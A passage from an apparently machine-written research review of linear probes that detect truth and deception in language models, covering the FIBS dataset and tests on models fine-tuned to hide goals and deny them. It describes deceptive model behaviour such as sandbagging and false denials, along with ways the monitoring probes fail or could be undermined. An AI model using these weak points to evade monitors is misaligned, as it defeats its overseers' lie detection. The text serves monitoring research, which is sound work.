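Neither option provides a threshold. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred each format on its own average. A monitor can't compute that average from a single conversation, so it would need a separate threshold for each format.

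### Earlier text that should change the answer

Whether a probe's output should change with earlier text depends on what it is meant to detect. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) trained probes to recover what is true in the situation a text describes, such as whether a chest is empty. Such a probe would be useless if its output didn't depend on the text, but most earlier text should not affect a probe for facts about the world.

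*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how much probes respond to relevant and irrelevant premises. In one of its datasets, the model reads a school science question, such as whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, and then a proposed answer. Premises before the answer may state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. The researchers also replaced the premises with unrelated ones or random characters. They trained some probes without premises and others with relevant premises always present. The table shows the results for logistic regression in Llama 2 7B, at the most accurate layer.

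| | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a correct answer after relevant premises | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Probability of a wrong answer after relevant premises | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Average probability without premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Effect of random characters, relative to relevant premises | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Effect of unrelated premises, relative to relevant premises | 0.90 | 0.58 |

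For the probe trained without premises, random characters changed the output about as much as relevant information did. These figures include changes in either direction, so the irrelevant text may have added noise without consistently pushing the output one way.

Training with premises roughly halved the relative effect of irrelevant text, but mostly because the probe responded more strongly to relevant text. For correct answers, the effect of relevant premises rose from 0.28 to 0.42. The effect of unrelated premises barely changed, from about 0.25 to 0.24, as estimated by multiplying those figures by the ratios in the table. The training data contained no irrelevant premises, so the probe had no examples to teach it to ignore them.

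With negation, probing a later layer could sometimes replace varied training data. But Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and insensitive to premises. When they shifted the premises' activations in Llama 2 13B away from "true" along the probe's direction, the probability of answers that followed from those premises fell by up to about ten percentage points. The position of one statement along the direction therefore partly determines the position of the next.

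### Why a false sentence affects the next one

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues explain this link by proposing that false statements tend to appear near other false statements in text. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a model can then predict the next words better if it assigns more probability to another falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat.

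The evidence comes from news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Two events from the same article were both marked as not having happened about twice as often as chance predicts. This support is indirect, because an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place contains no false claim.

They then built a small model to show how a truth direction could arise. Each training text has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". With probability $\rho$, both capitals are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that works out from the first pair which case it is in can predict the last token better. With many possible attributes, this saves

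$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits per text, which is 1 bit for $\rho = 0.5$ and 0.08 bits for $\rho = 0.99$.

In the simplest, one-layer version, training produces a model that checks a pair by adding vectors. "France" contributes a vector that amounts to "Paris minus France", and "Paris" contributes "France minus Paris", so the two largely cancel when the pair is correct. "Rome" contributes "Italy minus Rome", so nothing cancels after "France, Rome" and the activation vector is longer.

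The model then rescales every activation to the same length. After a true pair, this enlarges what remains, including the prediction for the next subject, so the model gives that prediction a higher probability. After a false pair, the leftover terms take up much of the length, so the prediction gets a lower probability. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that in this model a linear probe can separate true from false pairs only after the rescaling.

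In a version with more learned parts and $\rho = 0.99$, the model memorised the correct pairs within 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. A probe could then read it at the third token, where the text has named a new subject but not yet claimed anything about it, so the signal there concerns the passage so far. In a one-sentence text, "this sentence is false" and "this text is unreliable" are either both true or both false, so a probe trained on single sentences may learn either.

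Real models are far more complex, but Llama 3 8B shows the predicted sensitivity. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct word was about 4.5 times as likely after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues did not measure a probe's scores on the next statement, so the size of the bias in an ordinary truth probe is still unknown.

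### Conversations that reverse the ranking

Longer conversations can do more than weaken a probe. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions and read the activation at the answer word. They supplied both answers to each question, so they could compare the probe's score $\phi$ for the correct answer $a^{+}$ with its score for the wrong one, $a^{-}$. They added up the differences over all questions $q_i$:

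$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\right].$$

Like AUROC, the margin ignores a uniform shift in the scores. It is negative when the wrong answers score higher overall.

In the first test, the user announced that it was "opposite day" and asked for the opposite of every real answer. A probe trained on questions with no preceding text had a clearly positive margin at the start, which shrank after the announcement and became negative after two examples of reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that this probe detected which answer the model was supposed to give, so they added opposite-day versions of the questions to its training data.

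They then replayed two existing conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it praises the power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The new probe's margin stayed positive for general science questions, but in both cases it turned negative for questions on the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way.

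| Share of questions Gemma answered correctly | No preceding text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The researchers count a denial of conscious experience as factual, which is open to dispute. They included the chakras conversation because its answers are less ambiguous.

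Including opposite-day prompts in the training data therefore did not protect the probe. We can use a simple model of the activation to infer what the conversations changed. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let $e$ be 1 if the model is supposed to give that answer and −1 if not. Suppose the activation contains $e\,u + m\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and $m$ is another signal that equals $\tau$ in ordinary questions. On opposite day, $e$ changes sign and $m$ does not, so a difference-of-means probe trained on equal amounts of both kinds of data learns only $v$. This probe would have kept working if the conversations had reversed only $e$. It failed, so the conversations must also have reversed $m$.

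The difference may be that a model on opposite day gives answers it treats as wrong, while the character in the chakras conversation presents its claims as true. An opposite-day prompt is also only one additional kind of context, so this result is weak evidence about how a probe trained on hundreds of varied conversations would perform.

The reversal appeared in every layer where the probe could reliably identify correct answers to general questions. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. CCS probes did no better, usually scoring below chance on topic questions after a conversation and often on general questions too.

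### Text that is neither true nor false

Lampinen and colleagues kept the probe fixed while the activations changed. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) instead kept the activations of sixteen models fixed and changed which statements the probe had to count as true.

Dies and colleagues' data included statements about invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", and statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They first trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it with one additional group labelled as true and counted how many of its judgements changed.

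| Group added to "true" | City locations | Medical uses of drugs | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

For word definitions, about a third of the tested judgements changed from "true" to "not true" when the invented names were added. The activations for invented names lie close to those for true and false statements, while those for fiction form a separate cluster. Dies and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar content exposes a weakness in how models represent truth.

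However, relabelling gives the probe a different task, so the boundary could change even if the model represents truth clearly. The amount of relabelled data also varied. There were about 3,500 invented definitions and 2,469 true ones, so the invented ones made up most of the new "true" class. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since relabelling the fictional definitions, which were about as numerous as the true ones, changed far fewer judgements.

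Conversations are full of greetings, questions and stories that are neither true nor false. A probe trained only on true and false sentences still gives these a score, but its training doesn't determine what that score should be. The small talk in the longer conversations that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens used may also have caused this problem.

### A fault in the probe or a change in the model

Any reversal is a failure if the probe is meant to detect factual errors, but a reversal may be correct if the probe is meant to detect what the model represents as true. The effect of random characters can't be correct for either purpose. The chakras conversation is harder to judge because the model's answers changed along with the probe's scores.

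Steering provides some evidence of a real change. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction that made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" when no text preceded the question. The same intervention made it more likely to answer "No" after the chakras conversation, but the effect did not reverse after the consciousness conversation. The experiment used activations from just before the answer, so it doesn't directly test the direction that the truth probe reads.

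The model's susceptibility also varies from claim to claim. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, trained probes on sentences of the form "Given x, P". They define the stability of a claim $P$ as the share of other statements $x$ that the model does not reject for which $P$ still scores above the threshold for belief. Among claims that the model supported equally strongly when presented alone, the model changed its position more on the less stable ones when a user repeatedly challenged it, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic. So a probe can detect instability that also appears in the model's behaviour.

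Even a real change may not be a lasting change of belief. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the ranking of answers about consciousness switched back and forth as the speaker changed. In the chakras conversation, when the researchers added a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered but stayed below zero. Science-fiction stories that the model had apparently written at the user's request had much less effect than conversations in which it had apparently made the claims itself. Lampinen and colleagues therefore interpret the reversals as role-play.

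On this reading, the probe may detect what is true according to the current speaker. Single factual sentences can't separate this from truth itself, because they don't include a speaker who is wrong. A researcher could test whether more varied data would separate them by training one probe on the same questions before and after many different conversations, then testing it on a conversation left out of training. Lampinen and colleagues used the conversations to choose a layer but did not train on them. If such a probe failed even on conversations from its training data, the activations at the answer word would probably not contain a stable linear signal of the facts, and more data would not help.

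A monitor that checks facts could copy each claim out of the conversation and run the model on it alone, as in the probe's training. This would remove the preceding text, which a closing phrase can't do, and with it the influence of the role. But the monitor would have to replace words such as "she" or "there" with what they refer to. The method also wouldn't suit a lie detector, because it wouldn't show what the model represented as true when it made the claim.

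## Twenty-eight families of falsehood: variety against quantity at large scale

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained their widely copied deception probe on very narrow data: simple factual sentences that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96% of more realistic lies at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction changed only the threshold, so the probe ranked replies as well as before.

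Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained another of their probes only on the answers "Yes" and "No" to the question "Are you being deceptive?". Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the probe's direction is the opposite of what we would expect, and that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose it based on test results. The training data was too narrow to settle which end of the direction corresponds to deception.

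More varied training data does not always help. Cooney and colleagues also trained the first kind of probe on the more varied datasets from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Median balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested varied training data on a much larger scale. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each drawn from one source or one kind of setting. They also measured separately how much adding families and adding transcripts improves a probe.

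### What the labels record

FIBS labels a transcript by whether the final reply contains a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes is false. The definition ignores intent, so misleading but true statements don't count. A true statement does count if the model believes it is false. The target therefore lies between those of the truth probes and the deception probes in earlier sections.

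Establishing what a model believes is hard, so the training data contains almost only falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript alone. In one example, a user pastes a product description of a lamp with a 150-watt bulb, and the assistant's summary gives 100 watts. When the user asks for the exact wattage, the assistant repeats the error. The correct figure is in the transcript, so the label is the same for any competent model a researcher probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues call such cases contextual falsehoods. They reserved introspective falsehoods, where the label depends on what a particular model believes, for testing.

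Nineteen families, which contain 76% of the transcripts, add a follow-up question to an existing conversation. When the question is "Did you respond truthfully just now?", four cases are possible.

| Earlier answer | Reply to the follow-up question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | "Yes" | No falsehood |
| Honest | "No" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "Yes" | Falsehood |
| Deceptive | "No" | No falsehood |

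The label is the XOR of whether the earlier answer was deceptive and whether the reply admits a fault. A probe that detects only one of these features is right half the time. In 17 of the 19 families, each of the four combinations of the features has the same number of transcripts.

The other nine families include games in which players hide their roles, negotiations over second-hand goods, conversations in which a user presses the assistant to abandon a correct answer, and replies that misreport the output of a software tool.

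### Keeping other features from revealing the label

With so many sources, features such as length could easily come to predict the label. Hollinsworth and colleagues took several steps to prevent this:

- **Labels:** exactly half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the two labels are equally common within every family, so recognising the family does not help.
- **Length and number of messages:** the researchers sorted each family into bins by each of these properties. They removed transcripts with the over-represented label until the share of falsehoods in every bin was within 6 percentage points of the share overall.
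- **Family size:** no family has more than 8,000 transcripts.
- **Wording:** about a third of the replies to follow-up questions are fixed text, such as "Yes, I was being straight with you." The same words appear with both labels, so only the preceding conversation shows which one is correct.

Probes trained on contrasting prompts can learn to detect the prompt. The researchers obtained most of the false replies by giving a model a hidden instruction to lie, then deleted the instruction from the stored transcript so that the probe's input did not include it. Because the replies might still show signs of the instruction, they also collected truthful replies under hidden instructions. In one of the games, innocent players rarely lie without being told to, so all their false statements come from hidden instructions. The guilty players' false statements come from ordinary play, and most of their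 truthful ones come from an instruction to tell the truth or confess.

This mixing is incomplete. In the follow-up families, honest replies after an honest answer need no instruction, while generated replies in the other three groups do. A rule that labels every instructed reply false would therefore be right in three of the four groups. In a second game, all the instructed statements are false. We don't know whether instructions leave traces strong enough for a probe to use, but the balancing does not rule this out. Variants of one model, Gemma 3 27B, also wrote 47% of all replies.

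The labels seem reliable. The researchers generated 455,899 transcripts and kept only those on which four inexpensive language models all agreed with the intended label. They compared a sample with the verdicts of a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, and estimated that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. Requiring all four models to agree probably removed many subtle falsehoods, so the remaining ones may be easier to detect than those a monitor would encounter.

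Two of the models under study wrote 3% and 0.7% of the transcripts, and the others wrote none. Training on other models' lies could teach a probe the wrong features, but a change of subject may matter too. Kirch and colleagues (2026) tested probes for eight kinds of model behaviour and found that deception probes lost the most AUROC when the domain of the data changed.

### More transcripts or more families

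Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on long tasks that a model carries out in steps, using software tools. In half of the runs, the model also had a hidden second aim that the user had not requested. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "Yes" from its score for "No". The subtraction cancels anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally, including many of the uniform shifts that misled probes in earlier sections. The AUROC measures how well this difference separates steps taken after the model began pursuing the second aim from all other steps.

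The comparison covers four kinds of probe, each reading six layers. The simplest averages the outputs of six linear probes at the last token. The second replaces the linear probes with small neural networks. The third, EFC, summarises how the activations vary together over the final question and answer. The fourth, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and layers. For the largest Qwen model, which has 397 billion parameters, the six linear probes together have about 25,000 trainable parameters and the axial probe has 7.3 million.

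More transcripts improved every kind of probe. To see whether the gains had stopped, the researchers compared probes trained on 39,000 transcripts with probes trained on the full set of 152,980, using three large models. The table shows the change in AUROC.

| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | +0.003 | +0.007 | +0.004 |
| Small neural network | +0.006 | +0.175 | +0.005 |
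| Axial | +0.010 | +0.026 | +0.004 |
| EFC | +0.007 | +0.002 | +0.0005 |

Nine of the twelve 95% intervals exclude zero. Most of the gains are small, but the best probe's AUROC was 0.987, which left little room for improvement. Both sets cover the same 28 families. The smaller set has equal numbers of transcripts from each, and the probes improved even though the full set is less balanced, with over five times as many transcripts from the largest family as from the smallest.

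To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers fixed the total number of transcripts and changed the number of families. They put the families in random order, took the first 1, 3, 7, 14 or all 28, and drew the same number of transcripts from each family. With ten random orders and four kinds of probe, this required 640 probes, all on Qwen3.5-397B.

| Training transcripts | Effect of more families on average AUROC |
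|---|---|
| 3,000 | Results vary too much between random orders to tell |
| 6,000 | Gains in 15 comparisons, including up to 0.049 over a single family |
| 15,000 | At most 0.015 |
| 39,000 (14 or 28 families only) | At most 0.005 |

Of 108 comparisons between a smaller and a larger number of families, 16 showed a gain with a 95% interval above zero and one showed a loss. If variety had no effect, we would expect about five such results, split between gains and losses. The comparisons overlap, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests a real benefit at 6,000 transcripts. That benefit came mostly from moving beyond a single family. Above 6,000 transcripts, the lines for different numbers of families are nearly flat.

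At 3,000 transcripts, the axial probe's results varied most between runs when it used all 28 families. Those ten runs differed only in which transcripts they drew, so the variation comes from the small sample, not an unlucky choice of families. This noise could hide a useful effect of variety at this size.

No family has 15,000 transcripts, so the experiment can't show what a very large dataset of a single kind would achieve. The researchers also did not repeat it on other models or on lies that the transcript does not reveal.

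### Why probes for correct answers showed the opposite

For the probes that Liu and colleagues trained on many kinds of task, the number of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples. Both patterns can follow from the calculation used for their result, with its common direction $t_0$ and its dataset-specific directions, which here belong to families and each have length $\lVert u\rVert$. For $K$ families, $N$ transcripts in total and unit noise in $D$ dimensions, the probe's AUROC on a new family is

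$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert t_0\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert t_0\rVert^2 + \lVert u\rVert^2/K + D/N}}\right).$$

The table uses a common direction of length 1.5 and $D = 24{,}576$, the number of entries in six layers of Qwen3.5-397B. The other figures are invented.

| Length of the family-specific part | 3,000 transcripts, 1 family | 3,000, 28 families | 39,000, 1 family | 39,000, 28 families |
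|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Extra transcripts bring nearly all the improvement when the family-specific part is short. When it is long, a probe trained on a single family stops improving early, and more families are essential. The FIBS results look like the first row, so we need to explain why its families would have so little specific to them that could mislead a probe.

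One reason may be that each family is already varied. The follow-up questions come from thirteen categories, and a language model wrote about half of them for the specific conversation. False replies include invented details, blunt contradictions and giving in to the user. The researchers also translated some conversations and rewrote some replies in another style. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, used one template per dataset, so a single FIBS family may contain more kinds of variation than several of their datasets. Every added transcript is also a new conversation, so the experiment separates the number of families from the number of transcripts but doesn't completely separate variety from quantity.

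The balancing within families should have a similar effect. If length, wording and earlier honesty don't predict the label within a family, a probe has fewer family-specific shortcuts to learn. There would then be fewer errors for additional families to average out.

The follow-up question is another possible explanation, because most of the training data and the main test share it. A feature that never varies in training does no harm if it stays the same in testing. The question may also bring information about the earlier text to the last tokens, like the closing phrase that Ichmoukhamedov and Martens added to their conversations. If all families ask the model to judge its own previous answer, they may rely on one direction that a probe can learn from any of them. The exact wording matters little in larger models. Changing it moved a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 in the 2-billion-parameter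 Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 in those with at least 9 billion. Training a probe with follow-up questions and then testing it on these tasks without them would show how much their presence contributes.

Greater probe capacity is a weaker explanation. At 15,000 and 39,000 transcripts, the number of families made as little difference to the linear probes as to the others. If only large probes could learn a general rule from a few families, the linear ones should have kept improving as families were added. Capacity may still help explain why quantity mattered, since a probe that reads six whole layers has more to fit than one restricted to a few preselected attention heads.

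The kind of target probably matters more. Every FIBS family applies the same definition, and in nearly all of them a model can recognise the falsehood by comparing the reply with earlier text. The long tasks also expose the falsehood, because the transcript records what the model did before it denied doing anything else. In the data of Liu and colleagues, "correct" could refer to a historical fact, the sentiment of a film review or the best ending for a sentence. These judgements draw on different knowledge and skills, so their directions are more likely to differ. Varying the number of families might matter more for a test that requires a different kind of judgement.

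The measures also differ, since Liu and colleagues report accuracy and this experiment reports AUROC. Part of their gain may come from a better threshold, which would not change AUROC. Subtracting the two answers' scores also removes many shifts before the comparison. If variety helps mainly by correcting thresholds, this experiment would miss much of the benefit.

### Lies that the transcript cannot reveal

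Hollinsworth and colleagues used three tests in which the text alone does not determine the label. In the first, they took a model's answer to a multiple-choice question as its belief if it gave that answer ten times out of ten. They then gave the model a hint, presented as an answer key, that favoured a different option. If the model switched without mentioning the key, they asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe separated lies from honest replies almost perfectly.

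This case resembles the sycophantic lies that probes trained on plain factual claims failed to detect. FIBS contains three families about giving in to a user, so the training data included a related kind of lie. The question also changes what the probe has to judge, from the wrong answer itself to the false claim about how the model arrived at it.

Thresholds transferred less well than rankings. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS replies. On the larger models, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies and flagged at most 7% of honest replies. The linear and small neural-network probes caught at most 42% of the lies when the model's written reasoning was absent. On the two smallest models, the axial and EFC probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest replies.

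The second test used 90 politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer with false statements. The questions come from *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026). All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. The researchers kept only answers that a judging model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive, so the test leaves out borderline cases. Even so, at the preset threshold the linear probe caught only 17% of the deceptive answers from Kimi K3, while the axial and EFC probes caught all of them.

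For the third test, the researchers used eight versions of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven of the versions came from Cooney and colleagues. The probes had to distinguish a false denial of the model's own goal from true denials of goals it did not have. The table compares the axial probe with the model's self-report, measured as how much more probable an admission is than a denial when the model is asked whether it was truthful.

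| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe, AUROC | Lies caught at 2% false alarms | Self-report, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 50% | 0.92 |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 37% | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 17% | 0.91 |
| Underperforms at maths in English | 0.63 | 5% | 0.72 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 48% | 0.97 |
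| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 25% | 0.96 |
| Promotes a fictional cloud provider | 1.00 | 94% | 0.99 |

Despite a median AUROC of 0.908, at a low rate of false alarms the probe missed more than half of the lies in six of the eight models and about half in another. It also had no clear advantage over self-report, whose median AUROC was 0.913. On these questions, the probe may largely be detecting the answer that the model would give if asked. Such a probe would still be useful, but a model that had learned to control its answer to the follow-up question could undermine it.

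The cloud-provider model is the best evidence that the probe responds to more than the wording of the denial. The model has its hidden goal only when the system prompt labels the user as an enterprise customer, and with free users it behaves like the original model. The probe flagged 94% of its denials of the goal to enterprise customers, which are lies, but only 2% of similar denials to free users, which are true.

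The maths model is the clearest failure. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that it doesn't represent itself as having its goal when the prompt contains only a question about that goal. A language model trained to answer questions about activations also had the most difficulty with this model. When the researchers placed a maths problem and the model's answer before the question, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the probe works once the belief is active. But the transcript then contains an example of the behaviour that the model denies, which makes the test more like the contextual falsehoods in the training data. Adding such an example raised AUROC for all eight models, so the improvement doesn't show that the probe can detect the denial without one.

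### An earlier failure on the same models

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much less favourable conclusion with 13 modified models, built from two closely related Qwen models. They worried that earlier models of this kind might have learned to make false claims without believing anything different, so they trained theirs on examples in which the written reasoning states the hidden belief and the answer denies it. On new questions, such as translations whose grammar depends on the user's gender, the models with a hidden belief about gender acted on it in 60% of cases for one base model and 78% for the other.

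On ordinary lies that followed a prompt, the probes did better on more capable models. They did much worse on the modified models.

| Probe | Prompted lies, balanced accuracy | Modified models, balanced accuracy | Modified models, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy was close to guessing, but its AUROC shows that some signal remained, so a misplaced threshold caused part of the failure. The first probe also did poorly when a prompt, rather than fine-tuning, produced the hidden belief about gender. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on that version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused that probe's decline.

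Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with the "Did you lie?" probe on the seven kinds of model they had borrowed. That probe's training data was extremely narrow, consisting of questions about which country a famous city is in, each answered honestly or falsely and followed by a question about lying.

| Probe | Training data | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?", one layer | Questions about cities | 0.75 |
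| Linear, one layer | FIBS | 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer |
| Axial, six layers | FIBS | 0.94 |

The larger and more varied dataset explains at most part of the gain of 0.19. The single-layer linear probes also learned from FIBS, yet at the least favourable of the four deeper layers they did no better than the probe trained on cities. The researchers estimate that the architecture accounts for at least 0.09 of the gain, which leaves at most about 0.11 for all other differences, including the test questions, the choice of honest replies and the training data. Even that figure depends on using the test results to choose the best layer. On the maths model, the probe trained on cities did slightly better than the axial probe, with an AUROC of about 0.74 compared with 0.70.

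## Removing unwanted directions without collecting new kinds of data

Varied training data takes a lot of work to collect. Hollinsworth and colleagues generated more than 450,000 transcripts to build FIBS. An easier option would be to keep a narrow training set and stop the probe from using directions that work only on that set. Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried this with deception probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*.

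They trained on one dataset, in which the model plays a character with an opportunity to lie, and tested on three others. In two of these, the model is a trader who has used inside information and either reports on the trade or answers a direct question about it. In the third, the model deliberately underperforms on some tasks ("sandbagging"). The training data contained 172 deceptive and 59 honest examples, not counting ambiguous replies. An activation has 4,096 entries, so many directions separate these 231 examples perfectly, and most of them may not work on other data.

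### Restricting a probe to some principal components

Principal components are a way of describing a cloud of points by the directions in which it spreads. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the first component is

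$$v_1 = \operatorname*{arg\,max}_{\lVert v\rVert = 1} v^{T}\Sigma v,$$

and each later $v_k$ maximises the same quantity among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The calculation does not use the labels.

The coordinate of an activation $h$ on component $k$ is $z_k = v_k^{T}(h-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average activation. A probe that may use only a set $S$ of components has the score

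$$s(h) = \sum_{k \in S} w_k z_k + b.$$

The probe is still linear, but it can't respond to anything perpendicular to the chosen components. Ying and colleagues erased directions to find out what different kinds of truth share, whereas the aim here is to make the probe transfer better.

Yoo and Skapars averaged the layer 15 activations over each reply, rescaled every entry to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the first 100 components of the role-play data. Probes trained on the test datasets using only these 100 components had AUROCs of 0.936 (trading report), 0.950 (direct question) and 0.869 (sandbagging). A probe trained on the full role-play activations reached 0.706, 0.874 and 0.606 on the same datasets. The 100 components therefore contain the necessary information, but the role-play probe uses the wrong direction. The trading report and sandbagging datasets are the informative ones,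 because the role-play probe already does well on the direct question.

### Which components transfer

Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search to find out whether any subset of components would do better. They started with an empty set and repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled test data, stopping when no addition gained more than 0.001. The role-play data still determined the weights. They chose the components on four fifths of each test dataset and measured the probe's AUROC on the remaining fifth. The search selected 8 to 15 components on average, and these probes came close to the AUROC of probes trained on the test datasets.

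They then looked for a simpler rule that would pick the same components. The components with the most variance did much worse on the trading report and on sandbagging, as did those with the largest weights in a role-play probe. The heavily weighted components transferred about as poorly as the full activations, and one of them mostly detects an explicit "No" or "Yes".

Ranking the components by the weights of a probe trained on the test data did not recover the subset either. It worked well for the trading report, but on sandbagging the resulting probe scored below 0.5, probably because the ranking ignores the sign of the weights. A component that separates lies from honest replies in both datasets, but in opposite directions, ranks high even though its weight learned from role-play has the wrong sign for the test data. The greedy search avoids such components because it tests each candidate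 with the weights learned from role-play.

Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but their search found a different one for each test dataset. Five components appear in two of their three lists of selected components, and none appears in all three. A researcher facing a fourth kind of lie would have to search again with new labels.

They also tried a selection method that needs no test data. For each component, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest coordinates and the eight with the lowest. They asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful that contrast would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs. One component that scored 6 contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details. Another, which mainly separates talk of medical leave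 from talk of project status, scored 3, although the greedy search had chosen it for two datasets.

| Probe | Trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, 19 components rated by GPT-5-mini | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components from the greedy search | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

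Selecting components by GPT-5-mini's ratings gave 78% of the greedy search's improvement on the trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. Keeping the 19 components with the most variance did worse on both, as did keeping the 81 that the ratings excluded. No test example influenced which components Yoo and Skapars kept, so this is a test on a held-out shift. However, their choice of layer did rely on other domains, since they took it from Ying and colleagues' cross-domain tests. The evidence also covers only one model and one training dataset.

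### What constant data cannot reveal

GPT-5-mini contributed general knowledge of how people lie, which the role-play data does not contain. Four points are enough to show that, without outside information, no method can correct for a feature that never varies in training.

Suppose an activation has two entries. One is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The other is the XOR of truth and the presence of the name "Alice:", with 1 for on and −1 for off. We don't know which entry is which.

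| Statement | Truth in entry 1, XOR in entry 2 | XOR in entry 1, truth in entry 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Bob:", true | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| "Bob:", false | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| "Alice:", true | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| "Alice:", false | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

If every training statement begins with "Bob:", the training data is identical in both cases, so any procedure that uses only this data will produce the same probe in both. If that probe scores (1, −1) above (−1, 1), it ranks "Alice:" statements correctly in one case and backwards in the other. If it scores them equally, it does no better than chance in either case.

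Choosing among principal components doesn't help. The two training points lie on a line through (1, 1), so the first component mixes both entries equally, and the training data doesn't vary along the second. A probe on the first component gives every "Alice:" statement a score of zero. Component selection can remove a feature that varies separately from the label in the training data, such as talk of medical leave, but it can't separate truth from a feature that matches it in every training example.

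High scores on new topics do not remove this doubt if the topics share a format. *Rift* (2026) trained probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B to detect lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and each probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But the paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the examples, and it leaves a test on another format to future work.

Several kinds of outside information could settle the matter:

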